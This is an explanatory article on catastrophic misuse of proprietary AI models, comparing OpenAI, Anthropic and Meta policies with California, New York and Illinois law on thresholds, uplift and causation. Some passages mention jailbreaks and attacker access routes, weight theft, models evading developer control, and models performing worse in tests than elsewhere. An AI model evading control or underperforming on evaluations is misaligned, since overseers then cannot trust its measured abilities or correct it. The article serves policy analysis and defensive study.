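# Catastrophic misuse of proprietary AI models: mass-casualty and large-scale economic harm

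## What counts as catastrophic misuse

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's deliberate use of an AI system to cause death, injury or economic loss on a very large scale. The systems at issue are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions, write software and can carry out long tasks on a computer with little direction. Most of the concern is about attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons by people who could not have carried them out without AI, and about cyberattacks or fraud campaigns larger than criminals could mount with human labour alone.

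The most capable models are proprietary, which means that their developers keep the weights private. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Outsiders can use a proprietary model only through a service run by the developer or a licensed partner. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, and the developer can no longer control how they are used.

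AI developers began publishing policies on catastrophic risk in 2023, and three American states have since defined it in law. The casualty thresholds in these texts differ by more than a factor of ten, and the texts also differ on how large a part the model must have played. How near the danger looks therefore depends a good deal on which definition is used. A model that gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon that could kill a hundred people is a catastrophic risk under California law, but a hundred deaths is well below OpenAI's own threshold.

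### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, as when a legitimate laboratory follows a model's mistaken advice and a pathogen escapes. Misalignment means that the system acts against the intent of both its users and its developer, for example by evading their control.

The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters because the remedies have little in common. A developer can counter misuse by identifying users, refusing dangerous requests and closing accounts, but none of this helps if the user is honest and the model is the problem. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on its models' most dangerous capabilities, has separate safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models. The risks also differ in where they arise. Meta's equivalent policy, the *Advanced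 AI Scaling Framework*, says that chemical, biological and cyber catastrophes are more likely to come from hostile use of models that outsiders can access, whereas loss of control may happen just as easily inside the company.

Some cases are borderline. A criminal may give an AI agent a broad goal and leave it to choose the victims and the method. Meta describes a scenario in which a person sets a swarm of drones on a malicious task and then exercises no meaningful oversight. This is still misuse, because a person wanted the harm, even though the model made most of the decisions. A harder case is an attacker who releases malicious software against one company and accidentally infects thousands, since the attacker intended a crime but not on that scale. Most of the definitions below don't separate out such cases, because they are based on deaths and financial losses, regardless of how much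 of the damage the attacker intended.

### Threat models and uplift

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, with what capability, by what steps and with what result. Without one, it is unclear how a model that "knows about" dangerous biology affects anyone's safety.

Meta builds its threat models from the end backwards. Its staff first name a catastrophic outcome, then work out scenarios that could be enough to bring it about, then list the abilities a model would need in order to help, and only then design tests for those abilities. The actor comes in early, because the same model is worth different things to different people. Meta lists three chemical and biological outcomes, and each pairs a kind of weapon with a kind of actor:

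- known weapons of medium impact in the hands of small groups with low or moderate skill;
- high-impact weapons, equivalent to known agents, in the hands of skilled people;
- biological weapons with new properties, which a skilled group with extensive resources develops.

A model that explains graduate-level science helps beginners a great deal but experts hardly at all. OpenAI similarly distinguishes between helping a novice produce a known threat and helping an expert devise a new one.

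The steps in between matter because an attack has to get through all of them. In an invented example, an attack has four stages, and an untrained group has a 50% chance of completing each of three stages and a 2% chance of completing the fourth. Its chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.25%. A model that makes one of the easy stages certain raises this to 0.5%, while a model that raises the chance of completing the hard stage from 2% to 20% raises it to 2.5%. The first model might look more impressive in a test because it gives perfect help with one stage, but it adds far less danger.

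Meta leaves nuclear weapons out of its main list because it considers access to materials the strong bottleneck, and an AI model supplies information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document the company wrote to satisfy legal requirements, gives similar reasons: an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment, and much of the necessary knowledge is classified. Biology and computer security get more attention because skill and knowledge make up more of what an attacker lacks in those fields.

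Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other resources open to them. It can be expressed as the chance of success with the model minus the chance of success without it. People disagree about which resources to assume the person has without the model. Meta defines an uplift study as an experiment whose control group has only existing resources, including textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. OpenAI compares its models with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before chatbots like today's were on the market.

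The choice of baseline can decide the result. If a beginner has a 5% chance of completing some task with the tools of 2021, a 30% chance with last year's AI model and a 34% chance with this year's (again, invented figures), the new model adds four percentage points against Meta's control group and 29 against OpenAI's baseline. With a moving baseline, a series of models could take beginners from near-certain failure to near-certain success without any single release adding much. A fixed baseline has the opposite fault, because it holds a developer responsible for help that a rival's model would have given anyway, and withholding the new model might therefore change little. The 2021 baseline is useful for measuring how dangerous the world has become, and the moving one for estimating what harm a refusal to release this particular model would prevent. Meta uses both, since it decides which outcomes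 belong in its framework by asking whether an actor could bring them about without any general-purpose AI.

### What a proprietary model changes

The developer of a proprietary model controls access to it, and so can monitor what people ask, refuse to answer, and suspend an account or withdraw the whole model if something goes wrong. The developer loses these controls once the weights are public. Users can remove the refusals with further training, and the developer can't see their conversations or recall the copies.

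That leaves an attacker with roughly four ways in.

The simplest way to misuse a proprietary model is through an ordinary account, using requests that hide their purpose or a "jailbreak", an input that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker may also use someone else's account, which defeats identity checks and makes the record of who did what unreliable.

A less obvious route to catastrophic misuse is through vetted access. Developers have good reason to loosen safeguards for some customers, such as security firms that need help finding software flaws and vaccine laboratories that need help with pathogens. Meta plans to make high-risk cyber capabilities available to qualified and trusted customers, and sees benefits in giving trusted scientists a version with fewer restrictions. Under such arrangements, preventing misuse depends more on vetting customers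 than on the model's safeguards. An employee of an approved organisation, or an intruder in its systems, then has access to capabilities that the public does not.

The last way is to steal the weights, which lets the thief use a proprietary model as if it were open-weight. OpenAI lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, a rule that several people must approve access, and detailed logs among its defences. California's law on advanced AI requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. They must also report any "critical safety incident", but the part of that definition on stolen weights covers only thefts that result in death or bodily injury.

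Meta tests its models against different adversaries depending on how outsiders can access them. For a closed release, its testers assume an adversary who has the same interface as any other outside user and the best known jailbreaks. They add an adversary who can train the model further if the weights are open or if customers can fine-tune the model on their own data through Meta's service. A proprietary model with a fine-tuning service therefore falls between a closed model and an open one. Controlling access protects the public only until someone releases an open-weight model of the same ability.

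### How large a harm has to be

A severity threshold is the number of casualties or the dollar amount of damage at which a law or framework calls a harm catastrophic, critical or severe. Companies set the highest thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used almost the same magnitudes in the 2023 first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes and criticises in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so the 2023 wording shows where the field started but may not reflect the company's current commitments. Meta gives no figures. It describes its cyber outcomes in terms of large-scale casualties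 or significant financial loss, and its general definition refers to devastating and potentially irreversible effects.

Legislators went lower. California's first attempt, Senate Bill (SB) 1047, set the bar at mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, according to Inside Global Tech. It passed the legislature in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) records. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, puts the line at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

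- gives expert-level assistance with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, quoted in the commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act*, had its own definition, with a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion. An amendment replaced it with California's definition, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill as it stood before signature, the Illinois General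 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's definition nearly word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition virtually identical to California's and New York's.

| Text | Standing | People | Money | Required link between model and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Company policy, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Outcome must be out of reach without frontier AI |
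| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Company document for compliance with SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Material contribution; single incident |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 | 2023 text; Anthropic has since revised the policy | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | Direct causation, and no such harm without the model |
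| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | Company policy, April 2026 | "Large-scale casualties"; no figure | "Significant financial loss"; no figure | Substantial contribution |
| California SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it | Mass casualties | At least $500 million | "Caused or materially enabled" |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Material contribution; single incident |
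| New York RAISE Act, first version | No longer law | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | "Caused or materially enabled" |
| New York RAISE Act, after amendment | Enforcement from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53; falls in share value do not count | As in SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |

The European Union's approach is based on types of risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, covers "systemic risks". OpenAI divides these into cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control in the document it wrote to satisfy both the Code and California's SB 53. It also gives SB 53's figures as an example of what falls within the definition, but mentions only "more than 50 fatalities", whereas the statute also counts serious injuries. This is a large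 omission for chemical attacks, which may injure many more people than they kill.

OpenAI thus works with two thresholds, and for property damage and financial loss the higher is at least a hundred times the lower. An attack that killed 400 people, or a cyberattack that cost $20 billion, would be a catastrophe under California law but not a "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework. The company says that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards cover lesser harms. This is a reasonable argument, because a policy that treats every serious crime as a catastrophe will leave less effort for the worst risks. The drawback is that the company's most demanding commitments apply to events that are rarer and harder to study than those the legislators chose.

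The money thresholds also measure different things. OpenAI's higher threshold covers economic damage in general, while the state laws count damage to property or loss of property. The laws define property to include intangible things, but a port left idle for a month by a cyberattack has lost output more than property, so it is unclear whether that loss would count. New York's law excludes falls in share value, but courts would have to settle other such questions.

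### How much of the harm must be the model's doing

Anthropic's 2023 definition covered devastation that was "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it". Read strictly, this excludes nearly all misuse. In a biological attack, people obtain and release the agent, while the model only gave advice weeks or months earlier. Anthropic clearly did not mean to exclude such cases, since the same policy listed misuse as one of the two main sources of catastrophic risk.

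The other half of the sentence, that the harm would not have occurred without the model, also has a problem. Suppose that two companies' models could each have given the decisive help, and the attacker used one of them. Without that model, the attacker would have used the other, so neither passes the test. As more developers reach the same level of ability, fewer models would count as causes of an attack.

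Later definitions require a weaker link between the model and the harm. An early draft of SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model, which is close to an uplift test. The bill's later wording was "caused or materially enabled". The first RAISE Act used the same phrase, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, a guide to the Californian law, notes that it also required the harm to be a probable consequence of what the developer did. SB 53 requires only a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will "materially contribute". Meta made a similar change in April 2026. Its earlier framework considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, which Meta explains as being the essential controlling factor in the outcome. Its main test is now whether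 the model would "substantially contribute", meaning that it is a material factor.

This wording covers misuse better, because several people and several tools can all contribute materially to one attack. But it is vague. SB 53 does not define "materially contribute", and Meta explains "substantially" as "material", which is no clearer. A developer that must judge the matter before release, with no attack to examine, has a lot of room to interpret the term.

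The Californian definition is narrower than its causal language suggests, however, because the model must also do one of the listed things. A skilled hacker might use a proprietary model at every stage of an attack, read each output, decide each next move and cause $5 billion in damage. The model would have contributed materially, but the cyber part of the definition covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, so on a literal reading this attack falls outside it. SB 1047 would have reached further, since it covered a model that "conducts or instructs" cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's own cyber category is also wider than California's and includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors, whether a human or the model is in control. The weapons part of SB 53 is similarly limited to "expert-level" help, and a crude attack may require less than that.

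### One incident or many small ones

All three state laws require that the casualties or the billion dollars in losses arise from a single incident. This requirement is easy to apply to a nerve gas release or a power grid failure, but hard to apply to fraud. If a criminal group uses a model to defraud 100,000 people of $20,000 each, the losses total $2 billion, twice the threshold. But if each fraud is a separate incident, the largest is $20,000. One could argue that the whole campaign is one incident, since one group ran it with one system, but SB 53 does not define "incident" as a standalone term, so the question is open.

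Unlike the other company policies, Meta's includes large-scale harm from long-running fraud, extortion and scams as one of its three catastrophic cyber outcomes. In Meta's scenario, a model picks victims, writes to them, gains their trust over time and moves the money, using tens of thousands of false accounts to do work that scam centres now do with staff. Each victim may lose only a modest amount, but Meta treats the total loss as catastrophic. This is somewhat inconsistent with Meta's own criteria, which require a catastrophic outcome to be felt at once or be impossible to remedy, and leave gradual harms to other parts of the company. Meta evidently accepted the inconsistency because of the amount of money involved.

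OpenAI also requires that a harm be immediate or irremediable, and it does not track fraud as a separate category. The definitions are therefore least reliable at covering economic harm that requires only cheap, continuous labour and no technical breakthrough.

### Public information and unintended harm

SB 53 excludes risk from information that a model gives out if that information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model here means a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The New York and Illinois texts contain the same exclusion. The likely reason is that models learn from textbooks and journals, and a law that treated every fact in them as a catastrophic risk would cover every model.

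The clause is a legal version of an uplift test. Its last words set a baseline that leaves out other AI models, so a developer cannot argue in its defense that a competitor's chatbot would have given the same answer. California's baseline is closer to OpenAI's comparison with 2021 than to Meta's control group, which may use existing models.

The exclusion's scope depends on the phrase "substantially similar form". It clearly covers a model that repeats a published fact. But much of what a beginner lacks is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A model may help by answering questions about a failed attempt as an experienced colleague would, and its diagnosis might not be public even if every fact in it is. OpenAI draws a similar line in its risk tiers for CBRN. A model that gathers public information within one field stays in the lowest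 tier, while one that offers something like direct conversation with a specialist, including accurate troubleshooting, is placed higher. The same reasoning suggests that the legal exclusion protects a model that acts like a search engine better than one that acts like a tutor. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers a model that collects scattered public facts and puts them in order for someone who could not have done so.

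Nearly every definition also includes harms that no one intended. SB 53 covers a model that evades its developer's control, and its clause on unsupervised conduct applies whether or not a criminal set the model to work. OpenAI tracks AI's ability to improve itself, and the CBRN category it uses for legal compliance covers accidents as well as attacks. Meta has a full section on loss of control. A developer's statement about a model's "catastrophic risk" therefore covers more than misuse, as does a state's published count of incidents under these laws, and readers can draw conclusions about misuse only if they know which part of the definition applied.

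### A critique from 2024 and what became of it

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher of AI at Carnegie Mellon University, published her critique of Anthropic's first policy in September 2024, when company policies were the only texts of this kind and no state had a law. She asked whether the policy measured what it claimed to measure and found six problems, two of which concern the meaning of catastrophe. The definition considered each model separately, although several models that are each below the danger threshold might exceed it together. Its phrase "directly caused" also left out indirect and contributing causes.

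The later texts largely include contributing causes, at least for misuse. They use phrases such as "materially contribute" and "substantially contribute", the kind of wording her objection called for. Her broader examples were an arms race between states set off by AI and misinformation that slowly destroys trust in democratic institutions. No threshold in the table would be met in either case until it ended in an identifiable disaster. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but describes its approach to it as exploratory.

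Meta's testing and SB 53 partly address the point about combined models. Meta tests a model together with the tools and software people might attach to it, and says it may also examine how an attacker could split a task among several models. Under SB 53, harm from a model combined with other software still counts if the model contributed materially. In both cases, though, the assessment is still of one developer's model.

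Her objection that Anthropic's safety levels had no defined top applies less to the newer documents. OpenAI and Meta both stop at a level they call critical, although as of April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards that level would require. She also doubted that red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, could ever establish that a model is safe. That doubt still stands, and OpenAI now treats the capabilities its testers elicit as a lower bound on what a model can do. More has changed on accountability. All three states forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits.

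One of her objections has gone almost unanswered. She asked why a catastrophe should begin at one number of deaths and not another, who had the authority to decide, and what would stop an interested party from arguing for a higher figure to escape the rules. OpenAI has explained its high bar in one sentence, and Meta avoided the question by giving no figures. SB 53's legislative findings contain no reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion, and New York went from 100 people to more than 50 when it aligned its law with California's. The agreement among the three states is weak evidence that the number is right, since two of them took it from the first. California's law provides for yearly reviews, starting in 2027, of its definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not of catastrophic risk.

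## The argument that the danger is near

The people who believe that catastrophic misuse is near do not base their case on a past attack. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and his co-authors published in October 2026, deals with a first attack that has yet to happen. The case rests on what AI models are becoming able to do, and on how costly it would be to learn the truth from a catastrophe. It has five premises:

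1. AI models are rapidly improving at tasks that matter for weapons and cyberattacks.
2. Tests may understate what a model can do, and they cannot prove that it lacks a capability.
3. Some people want to cause harm on this scale.
4. Good safeguards take time to build.
5. Nobody can undo a mass-casualty event.

The conclusion is that developers and governments should prepare before anyone has proved that a model can enable a catastrophe.

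An attack may still be unlikely. A model might be able to help with one next year without anyone using it that way for decades. The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that the preparations would remove enough risk to justify them. Much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

### What supports the premises

The best documented of the five claims is that AI capability is rising, which means reassuring findings go out of date quickly. In December 2024, researchers from several universities and AI companies reviewed the literature on AI and biological risk and essentially concluded that the language models and biological design tools of the time posed no immediate risk. By April 2025, OpenAI judged that its models were close to substantially raising the likelihood of bioterrorism, according to the forum post *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*. The two judgements don't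 strictly conflict, since the reviewers wrote only about the models they had. But a government that had based a long-term policy on the review would have had to reconsider that policy within months.

Test results are harder to interpret. A model that passes a test of a dangerous skill has the skill, but a failure means only that these testers, with these prompts and tools, did not get the model to show it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives examples of tests that underestimated models' abilities. By adding software around some models, outsiders have reportedly drawn stronger cyber abilities from them than pre-release tests had found. Experimenters have also seen models perform worse in tests than in other settings.

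The same paper also gives reasons why tests overstate ability. A model may have seen the answers during training, or it may find the right option in a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, and high scores often exaggerate how useful a model is in practice. Errors in testing therefore mean that models could be either more or less dangerous than they look. The argument also depends on the claim that underestimating the danger could do far more harm than overestimating it.

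There is plenty of evidence of criminal intent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* that criminal misuse "is already here". Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). But most criminals want money and have no reason to kill thousands of people, so these cases support the premise much better for economic harm than for mass casualties.

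For mass casualties, the argument relies on a small number of people. If 100 people in the world wanted to carry out a mass-casualty attack, and one person in 1,000 had the skill, the expected number with both would be 0.1, assuming skill and intent are unrelated. A model that increased the share of people with the skill to one in 50 would raise that number to 2, without changing anyone's intentions. These figures are invented, and skill and intent may well be related, because someone who spends years training as a scientist may have more to lose. Richard Moulange, a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the field has concentrated too much on novices and that actors of middling ability pose the greater danger.

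AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that jailbreaking had still become harder over time, and that the differences between systems usually depended on how much effort and money the company had spent. So safeguards improve with work, and a developer that starts the work after discovering a dangerous capability will be late. Governments are slower still, because major legislation usually takes years, while the best models improve significantly from month to month.

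The premise about irreversibility is true of deaths but only partly true of economic damage, because companies can restore systems from backups and insurers can compensate for losses. It also applies to the spread of the capability itself, since nobody can recall an open-weight model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, includes the judgement that containment becomes infeasible once such capabilities spread.

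### The papers of 2023

The argument took its current form in two papers from 2023, when the models on the market were much weaker. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identified three problems for regulators: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, it is difficult to stop people from misusing a widely available model, and the capabilities can spread quickly to models that nobody controls.

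They conceded that existing models did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. Their proposals covered models that *could* have such capabilities, because many of the precautions had to be taken before anyone knew whether a model had them. Nobody could predict when the danger would arise, so they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might be dangerous enough to warrant regulation. They wanted safety standards, reporting to regulators, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences.

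*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself is misaligned. Extreme harm means, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Because this rule assumes misuse, a developer does not have to estimate how many terrorists there are, which it is badly placed to do. But the rule also ignores probability. Shevlane and colleagues themselves remarked that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail, and the rule cannot account for that. The word "sufficient" also excludes a model that helps with only the hardest stage of an attack, however much danger it adds.

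They did not expect testing to be conclusive, because users might find new applications or ways of prompting after release. They therefore recommended that developers release models gradually and keep testing them.

### The warnings of 2026

Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly but evidence about risks emerges slowly, so policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait. The survey, published in February 2026 with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, supports most of the argument's premises but makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't endorse the conclusion. It also gives reasons not to overstate present harm. As of December 2025, AI had mainly made existing kinds of cyberattack faster or larger, and it was unclear how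 far the difficulty of getting materials still held back would-be makers of biological weapons.

The most urgent official warning came on June 22, 2026, from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the heads of the agencies wrote that advanced models would exceed industry expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they added. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) called the warning unprecedented.

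The statement covers only cyber security. It contains no figures and cites no evidence, so readers have to decide how much they trust agencies that see classified intelligence. The agencies told executives to fix known software flaws faster, replace unsupported systems, limit who can reach critical ones and rehearse their response to a breach. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

In the same month, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a wider warning about cybercrime, fraud, disinformation, biological and chemical threats, and autonomous weapons. According to Anadolu Agency, the Cambridge researchers considered cybercrime perhaps the most immediate risk. They wrote that current models remained limited in biology and chemistry and had significant safeguards, but that future models might need stronger oversight. They thought there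 was little time to prepare, but did not call for a halt to AI development.

Neither June warning is a claim that AI could cause mass casualties within months. The "months" refer to cyber capabilities, while the largest death tolls in the threat models come from biology, where the evidence is thinner. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has the same imbalance. Its assessment of misuse refers to strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud, but its discussion of biology relies on a warning that a group of international experts agreed on.

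### When safeguards are worth their cost

Someone who doesn't know the probability of a catastrophe can still work out how high it would need to be for safeguards to pay for themselves. Let C be the yearly cost of the safeguards, L the loss from a catastrophe, r the share of the risk that the safeguards remove, and p the yearly probability of a catastrophe without them. The safeguards save prL a year on average, so they pay for themselves when p is greater than C/(rL).

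In an invented example, C is $200 million, r is 0.8 and L is $100 billion, which is equivalent to 10,000 deaths valued at $10 million each. The break-even probability is then $200 million divided by $80 billion, or 0.25% a year. In this example, a government should pay if it expects such a catastrophe more often than once in 400 years.

That number is easier to judge in parts. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity. One serious attempt every four years, each with a 1% chance of success, gives a 0.25% chance of a successful attack per year.

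None of the inputs is known precisely. The table changes each one by a factor of ten, except that r cannot exceed 1.

| Change to the invented example | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.25% |
| Safeguards cost $20 million | 0.025% |
| Safeguards cost $2 billion | 2.5% |
| Safeguards remove all of the risk | 0.2% |
| Safeguards remove 8% of the risk | 2.5% |
| Loss is $1 trillion | 0.025% |
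| Loss is $10 billion | 2.5% |
| All three inputs favourable | 0.002% |
| All three inputs unfavourable | 250% |

In the last case, the safeguards would be worth their cost only if there were more than two catastrophes a year. The extremes differ by a factor of 125,000, so someone free to choose the inputs can use the formula to support almost any policy. The formula is still useful for identifying which input two people disagree about.

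Uncertainty about the probability of a catastrophe strengthens the case for safeguards. If annual probabilities of 0.025%, 0.25% and 2.5% seem equally likely, the figure to use is their average, 0.925%, which is almost four times the middle estimate. The highest estimate accounts for about 90% of that average. Not knowing the probability is therefore a poor reason to do nothing, unless one can rule out the high estimates.

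The share of risk removed, r, gets less attention than it should. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a 20% chance of an event tells a decision-maker little about whether a given action would change that chance. Suppose a proprietary model's safeguards would stop 80% of the attackers who rely on it, but half of those stopped would switch to an equally capable open-weight model. Then r falls to 0.4 and the break-even probability doubles to 0.5%.

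The break-even probability also depends on who bears the loss. If the developer would bear only 1% of it, through lawsuits and lost business, its own break-even probability is 25% a year, a hundred times the public's. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure, since much of the harm from AI falls on third parties. This is the main reason the argument's conclusion mentions governments as well as developers.

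The formula covers whether to pay for safeguards, but in practice the decision is often when to start. Suppose that the danger is negligible now but will jump to 2% a year in five years' time, and that safeguards take two years to build. A developer that runs them from today spends $1 billion before it needs them. A developer that waits for the jump saves the $1 billion but is exposed for two years, at an expected cost of 2 × 0.02 × 0.8 × $100 billion, or $3.2 billion. Starting today is therefore better if the probability of the jump is above about 31%. Starting two years before the jump would be cheapest, but nobody can reliably forecast when it will come.

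The method becomes unreliable when the probabilities are very small and the losses very large. A 1% chance of losing $10 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 trillion have the same expected cost, $100 million. Evidence on attempts and failures can help check the 1% estimate. But no record of past events can distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-100-million chance, and the lower probability would reduce the expected cost to $1 million.

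Very small estimates also depend heavily on the chance of a mistake. If an analyst calculates a probability of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analyst overlooked something that makes the true figure 1%, the overall probability is about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from a guess about the analyst's reliability.

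Worse, the same reasoning can support the opposite policy. A safeguard that slows medical research might have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the discovery that would have stopped a $100 trillion pandemic. The argument for preparation is therefore stronger when it is based on losses of billions or hundreds of billions of dollars, at probabilities that evidence can at least constrain, than when it is based on the end of civilisation.

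### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and people and organisations to keep control of it. Both worked on the International AI Safety Report, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

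They argue that the model is the wrong place to stop misuse. An earlier post, *AI safety is not a model property*, gives the example of a persuasive email, which may be marketing or phishing. The text can be identical in both cases, so training cannot make a model refuse only the criminal version. They want most defences at the places where attackers use what the model produces: email filters, software updates and, for a biological attack, checks on orders for dangerous materials. They accept that safeguards within the model can slow down casual attackers, but consider them insufficient.

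This argument works well for phishing but less well for detailed help with a weapon that has no innocent use, because the content reveals the purpose. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, another Knight Institute essay, reports the view that some outputs are harmful in themselves and that developers can deal with them most efficiently, although it finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling.

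The objection also does not refute most of the argument. Hospitals and power companies need time to replace old systems, so the premise about lead times applies to downstream defences at least as much as to safeguards in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less accept this in their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They write that policymakers must either invest heavily in resilience or face being forced into more onerous and less effective measures, such as restricting the spread of AI. They call such restrictions brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. The Five Eyes agencies' advice is also almost entirely about downstream defences.

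Model safeguards and downstream defences can be used together. If the safeguards stop 80% of attacks and the defences stop 80% of the rest, 4% get through (these figures are also invented). More get through if the same attackers tend to beat both, but the second layer still helps unless it fails in every case where the first does.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and do not quantify probabilities, whereas the argument for preparation is about outcomes far from the median. Because the break-even probability is 0.25% a year, the safeguards would still be worth buying even if AI turned out to be a normal technology in almost every respect.

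Other critics of the essay dispute its view of how fast AI will change things. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that this will overturn any judgement about what AI cannot do. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, makes the simpler point that AI's gradual effects so far do not show that it will keep behaving like past technologies. The second reply is sounder because it only removes a reason for confidence in the essay's view, while the first depends on a forecast at least as uncertain as the one it disputes.

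### Information that anyone can find

Another objection is that textbooks, journals and the internet already contain what a model could tell an attacker. Bengio and colleagues accept that much of the information is online, but reply that a model lets a novice find it faster, puts it in context, answers questions about a particular failure and can supply some tacit knowledge. They also report that other experts think novices still face serious barriers in obtaining equipment and materials and carrying out complex procedures.

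This dispute is largely about uplift, which experiments can measure. But a result for one model cannot settle the dispute for later models, because the objection was much stronger when chatbots mostly repeated their training data.

A newer version of the objection is that open-weight models can give the same help. This does not weaken the view that the danger is near, and if anything supports it, but it does lower r in the formula.

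### Predictions that can fail

Some critics say that no evidence could disprove warnings such as "we cannot rule it out." If a test finds no dangerous ability, the tester may have missed it, and if no attack happens, the safeguards may have worked.

The charge is fair against some of the warnings. The Five Eyes agencies, for example, named no event that would show by a given date whether they were right. The absence of an attack is also weak evidence at these probabilities. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 98.8% if the true figure is 0.25% a year, and 88% if it is 2.5%. Five such years would therefore be little help in deciding between those two figures, although they would be strong evidence against a figure of 50%.

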